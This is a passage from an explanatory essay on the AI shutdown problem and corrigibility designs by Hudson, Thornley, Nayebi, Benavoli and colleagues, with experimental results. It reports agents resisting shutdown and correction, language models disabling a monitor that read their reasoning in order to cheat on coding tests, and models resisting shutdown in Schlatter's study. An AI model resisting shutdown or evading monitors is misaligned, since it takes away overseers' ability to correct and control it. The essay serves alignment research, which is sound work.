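The agent also accepts requests only through channels its designers have chosen. If the owner cuts the power because the button has jammed, the agent still has its original reasons to resist. Hudson suggests using many channels, such as several buttons, a code phrase and a switch that triggers if someone disrupts the others.

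A longer version of the design covers other agents built by the original agent. It lets the original agent refuse requests on their behalf, and it penalizes building any agent that won't accept correction. The penalty needs a list of actions that count as building such an agent, and Hudson admits nobody has a full definition. For example, the list might not include creating control software for heavy machinery.

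A commenter on the post objects that the agent must first learn what would happen if it refused, and that this seems safe only in a simulation. Hudson replies that a pretrained model would need less practice, and that training any advanced AI outside a simulation raises similar difficulties. Even so, designers would have to let the agent refuse some real requests during training, because otherwise nothing would keep its predictions accurate. The commenter also doubts that trained models pursue their reward. Hudson agrees that they may not, but says this training would still reinforce accepting requests and never reinforce sacrificing something to avoid them.

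### Grid worlds and a coding test

Hudson first tested the design on small neural networks in a grid world. To reach a target, the agent had to cross two tiles that each triggered a shutdown 90 percent of the time. Only one was an approved channel, and the agent could disable each with a button. Agents with the transformed goal accepted the approved shutdown in 89 percent of 64 training runs, close to the maximum. Standard agents did so in 6 percent, and agents with a large extra reward for shutting down did so in 9 percent. When Hudson took away the power to refuse, 62.5 percent of the agents went out of their way to disable the approved tile.

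In another grid world, agents collected fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to pick only ripe fruit from then on. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. In the world with the most fruit, they picked an average of 0.3 pieces of supervised fruit and 5.4 pieces of ripe fruit per episode. Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in 95 to 98 percent of episodes. A large reward for accepting led agents to accept almost as often when fruit was plentiful, but only 74 percent of the time when it was scarce.

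Both tests support the claim that taking away an agent's power to refuse can push it to avoid correction in other ways. But the agents were tiny and chose among only a few moves.

Hudson's test on language models is much weaker evidence. Three models tried coding problems they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning. When their stated goal was to pass without getting caught, they used a command to disable the monitor 73 percent of the time. With a prompt based on the transformed goal, they did so 1 percent of the time. But that prompt told them to act as if they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the result mostly shows that they followed an instruction. As a next step, Hudson suggests applying the transformation in training.

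### Why a useful agent usually cares about its button

Hudson keeps an ordinary goal and changes how the agent is rewarded for serving it, while the philosopher Elliott Thornley would change the agent's preferences. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one.

According to the First Theorem, the result Thorstad discusses, an agent with a preference about the press will act on it. The Second Theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. According to the Third Theorem, a patient agent will accept losses now to influence a press later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. A factory agent willing to wait years for a new plant to pay off is therefore also willing to invest in controlling its switch.

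The theorems rely on the agent having complete preferences, so a small improvement to either of two tied options breaks the tie. Suppose an agent is indifferent between making 4 paperclips before a shutdown at noon and making 10 by evening. If it can make an eleventh by evening, it prefers to keep running. A similarly small improvement would break the tie that kept Soares and colleagues' agent away from its button.

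You can lack a preference between two options and still lack one after one of them improves. In Thornley's example, you may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after someone adds chocolate chips to the mint, although you prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No single scale of utility can represent this, because pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint. Thornley proposes training agents to lack a preference in this way between any two trajectories of different lengths. (A trajectory is everything the agent does and everything that happens to it until it shuts down.) The agent prefers 10 paperclips by evening to 9 by evening, and 4 by noon to 3 by noon. It has no preference between stopping at noon and in the evening, however many paperclips it makes in each case, and if it has to choose, it chooses at random.

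### From equal lengths to Neutrality+

An agent that chose at random whether to resist a shutdown would be alarming. But a capable agent rarely chooses between two certain lengths. Whatever it does, it has some chance of stopping at noon and some chance of running until evening, so its options are gambles over the same lengths. Suppose blocking the button takes a little wire:

| Action | Chance of stopping at noon | Paperclips if it stops at noon | Paperclips if it runs until evening |
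|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 4 | 10 |
| Block the button | 10% | 3.9 | 9.9 |

An ordinary paperclip maximizer blocks the button because it expects 9.3 paperclips if it does and 7 if it leaves the button alone. Thornley's agent has no preference between the lengths, so it gains nothing by moving probability from noon to evening. Only the last two columns matter to it, and leaving the button alone is better in both.

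In many choices, one action is better if the agent stops early and another is better if it keeps running. For these cases, Thornley adds further conditions and derives a rule called Neutrality+, under which the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The rule resembles a weighted sum for the following reasons. Shifts in probability between lengths don't matter, so an action's value can depend only on how well it does given each length. Doing better at one length and no worse at the others must raise that value. If the agent also treats gambles over these results in the usual way, an argument like Harsanyi's leads to a sum with fixed weights:

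V(a) = w1·E[U | a, stops at noon] + w2·E[U | a, runs until evening].

This is very close to Arbital's agent with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The main difference is that Arbital's formula combines two goals, while this one has a single goal and separates its results according to how long the agent runs, so nobody has to write a shutdown goal or decide how many paperclips a good shutdown is worth. The weights determine only how the agent trades early results against late ones. When two options are certain to have different lengths, the formula doesn't apply and the agent picks at random, whereas a blend would rank one above the other or score them exactly equal.

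Fixed weights have the same drawback here as in Taylor's design. Suppose an investment yields 2 paperclips if the agent stops at noon and 10 if it doesn't, while a quick job yields 5 if it stops and 8 if it doesn't. With equal weights, the agent chooses the quick job, which scores 6.5 against the investment's 6. If the real chance of stopping is 1 percent, the agent has chosen an average of 7.97 paperclips over an average of 9.92.

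*Corrigibility Transformation* criticizes the proposal for losses of this kind and for a more worrying effect. An agent that ignores the odds treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. After the owner presses the button, the agent may keep preparing for an afternoon when it will almost certainly be off, instead of making the machines safe.

The asteroid trick may also return if the formula uses ordinary conditional probabilities, because the agent can arrange to be stopped at noon whenever the afternoon looks bad. An agent certain that it couldn't influence its shutdown would have no reason to do this, so the result depends on how designers implement the rule.

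Thornley's aim is also narrower than corrigibility. The agent should leave the shutdown button working and under human control, but it need not repair a broken button or build helpers that obey one. The proposal covers only shutdown, so a designer who wanted to switch the agent from making paperclips to making staples would have to treat the change of goal as the end of the agent's trajectory.

### Training an agent to choose at random

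Thornley thinks a lack of preference is easier to train than good values, because it is simple and doesn't depend on what people want. The training method lowers an agent's reward when the agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, and prevents the agent from seeing or remembering its earlier choices.

For example, suppose an agent does a task twice and gets a reward of 1 each time it does well, but only half that the second time if it chooses the same trajectory length again. Always choosing the long trajectory earns 1.5. Tossing a fair coin each time earns 1.75 on average, because the agent repeats itself only half the time. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent can't do this because it doesn't know what it chose before.

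Thornley and several coauthors found that the method worked well on simple reinforcement learning agents, which learned to vary the length of their trajectories while still doing their task. This supports the first step of the argument, since the agents lacked the preference in Thornley's sense. It is only indirect evidence about what a capable agent would do when it could affect its own shutdown.

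A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit them. The factory's agent might swap a plan to make 10 paperclips by evening for a plan to make 4 by noon, since it has no preference between the two. It might then swap that for a plan to make 9 by evening, which is worse than the plan it started with. An agent that foresaw such losses might fill the gaps in its preferences, and then the theorems would apply to it again.

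Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Once it has given up 10 paperclips by evening, it never accepts 9. Some philosophers call this irrational, because the agent's choice depends on options it no longer has. Thornley answers that a designer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, and it clearly can.

### Ranking goals instead of weighting them

The most direct way to avoid weights is to rank the goals. An agent with a strict ranking compares its options on the top goal and looks at the next goal only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, using later letters only when the earlier ones match.

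The table shows what a ranking changes by comparing a blend at q = 0.8 with two rankings that both put shutdown above the task. It uses the two decisions that limited the choice of q in Taylor's design, one about a machine's off switch and the other about the size of a project.

| Decision | Blend, q = 0.8 | Shutdown score first | "Will it stop on command?" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with an off switch scores 9.5 on the task, the other 10 | Off switch | Off switch | Off switch |
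| Machine with an off switch scores 5 on the task, the other 10 | No off switch | Off switch | Off switch |
| Share of the project the agent runs | 100% | 0% | 100% |

An agent that maximizes the blend gives up its off switch once keeping it loses enough task points. An agent that ranks the shutdown goal above the task never does, whatever units the goals are measured in. However, if the top goal is a finely graded shutdown score, the agent never starts the project, because even the smallest project would leave some mess if it stopped halfway. Options hardly ever tie on such a score, so the agent hardly ever consults the goals below it. If the top goal is a yes-or-no question about the off switch, many options tie and the agent works at full speed, but it ignores the mess it would leave if stopped.

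Under uncertainty, whether the agent will stop on command is no longer a yes-or-no question but a matter of degree. If the agent ranks options by their probability of stopping on command, it will close the factory for a day to raise that probability from 99.9999 to 99.99991 percent. A designer could instead require only a minimum probability, but would then again have to choose a number. If the minimum is 99.9 percent, the agent will let its reliability fall to that level to make one more paperclip.

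Ranking obedience first doesn't stop the agent from blocking the button either. In the earlier example where a shutdown was worth 0, the agent could obey any press whether or not it had made a press less likely. Blocking the button and leaving it alone therefore tie on obedience, and the agent chooses blocking because it scores 8.1 on the task, compared with 5 for leaving the button alone.

### Five goals in order

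Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adds separate goals to close this gap. From highest to lowest priority, they are:

1. wait for a person's approval;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. say only true things;
4. avoid side effects, according to a version of Turner's penalty;
5. do the task.

The design is formally a weighted sum, but it works like a ranking because the task reward has an upper limit and the weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh a safety goal. Suppose task scores run from −10 to 10, and any action with side effects loses at least half a point on the fourth goal. Weights of 73, 50, 42, 41 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions, and the task's weight of 1 is about half a percent of the total. If side effects could be arbitrarily small, no finite weights would be enough, because some task gain would always outweigh a sufficiently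 slight side effect.

In a one-round version of the off-switch game, Nayebi proves that this agent always waits for approval, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. The result holds even if the agent is sure of its goal and the person judges badly. Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, stopped deferring to Alice once she made too many mistakes, but Nayebi's agent would keep asking her. It would also ask about every trivial step, even when it is sure of the answer, because waiting outranks usefulness.

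A worry about any ranking is that a mistake in a top goal overrides everything below it. In response, Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned its goals imperfectly. This probability rises at most in proportion to the errors in the learned goals and in the agent's planning, and wider gaps between the weights lower the bound. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents.

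The bound covers only what the five goals measure. For example, a true but carefully chosen remark could persuade the owner to approve a bad plan without breaking the rule against lying. Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good on average. To rule that out, Nayebi relies on two of Carey and Everitt's conditions, vigilance and caution.

### Making the gap infinite

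In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that the utility gap between obeying and disobeying a shutdown instruction should be too large for any finite task reward to close. They start with a robot whose utility is the sum of two scores, one for how it responds to a shutdown instruction and one for its task. The robot resists shutdown if it always prefers to stay on, and it is useless if it always prefers to stop. Its preference therefore has to depend on what the person says, so that it prefers to stop after "shut down" and to continue after "don't shut down".

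If obeying has any finite score, a valuable enough task would still justify evading the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give up the Archimedean property, which is roughly the assumption that enough small amounts always add up to more than any large one. In their design, no number of paperclips is worth as much as one act of obedience. They point out that many ethical theories contain strict priorities like this, but concede that a preference that changes with the instruction is hard to learn from data about people's choices.

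Benavoli and colleagues have a separate reason for wanting incomplete preferences, which concerns the person rather than the robot. Developers usually train language models on comparisons in which people must pick one of two answers. Someone who finds the answers incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes everyone can rank everything will treat this as a mistake. As Rob's case showed, a robot that thinks people often make mistakes has less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot's model of people has to allow for options that people can't compare.

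Developers have also begun to publish rankings in plain language. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models puts human control above finishing a task, *THE Journal* reported in September 2026, but Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A model may not follow a written ranking. Developers generally intend a model's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, to take precedence over what users ask. Yet when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, most of the models they tested became more likely to resist being shut down.
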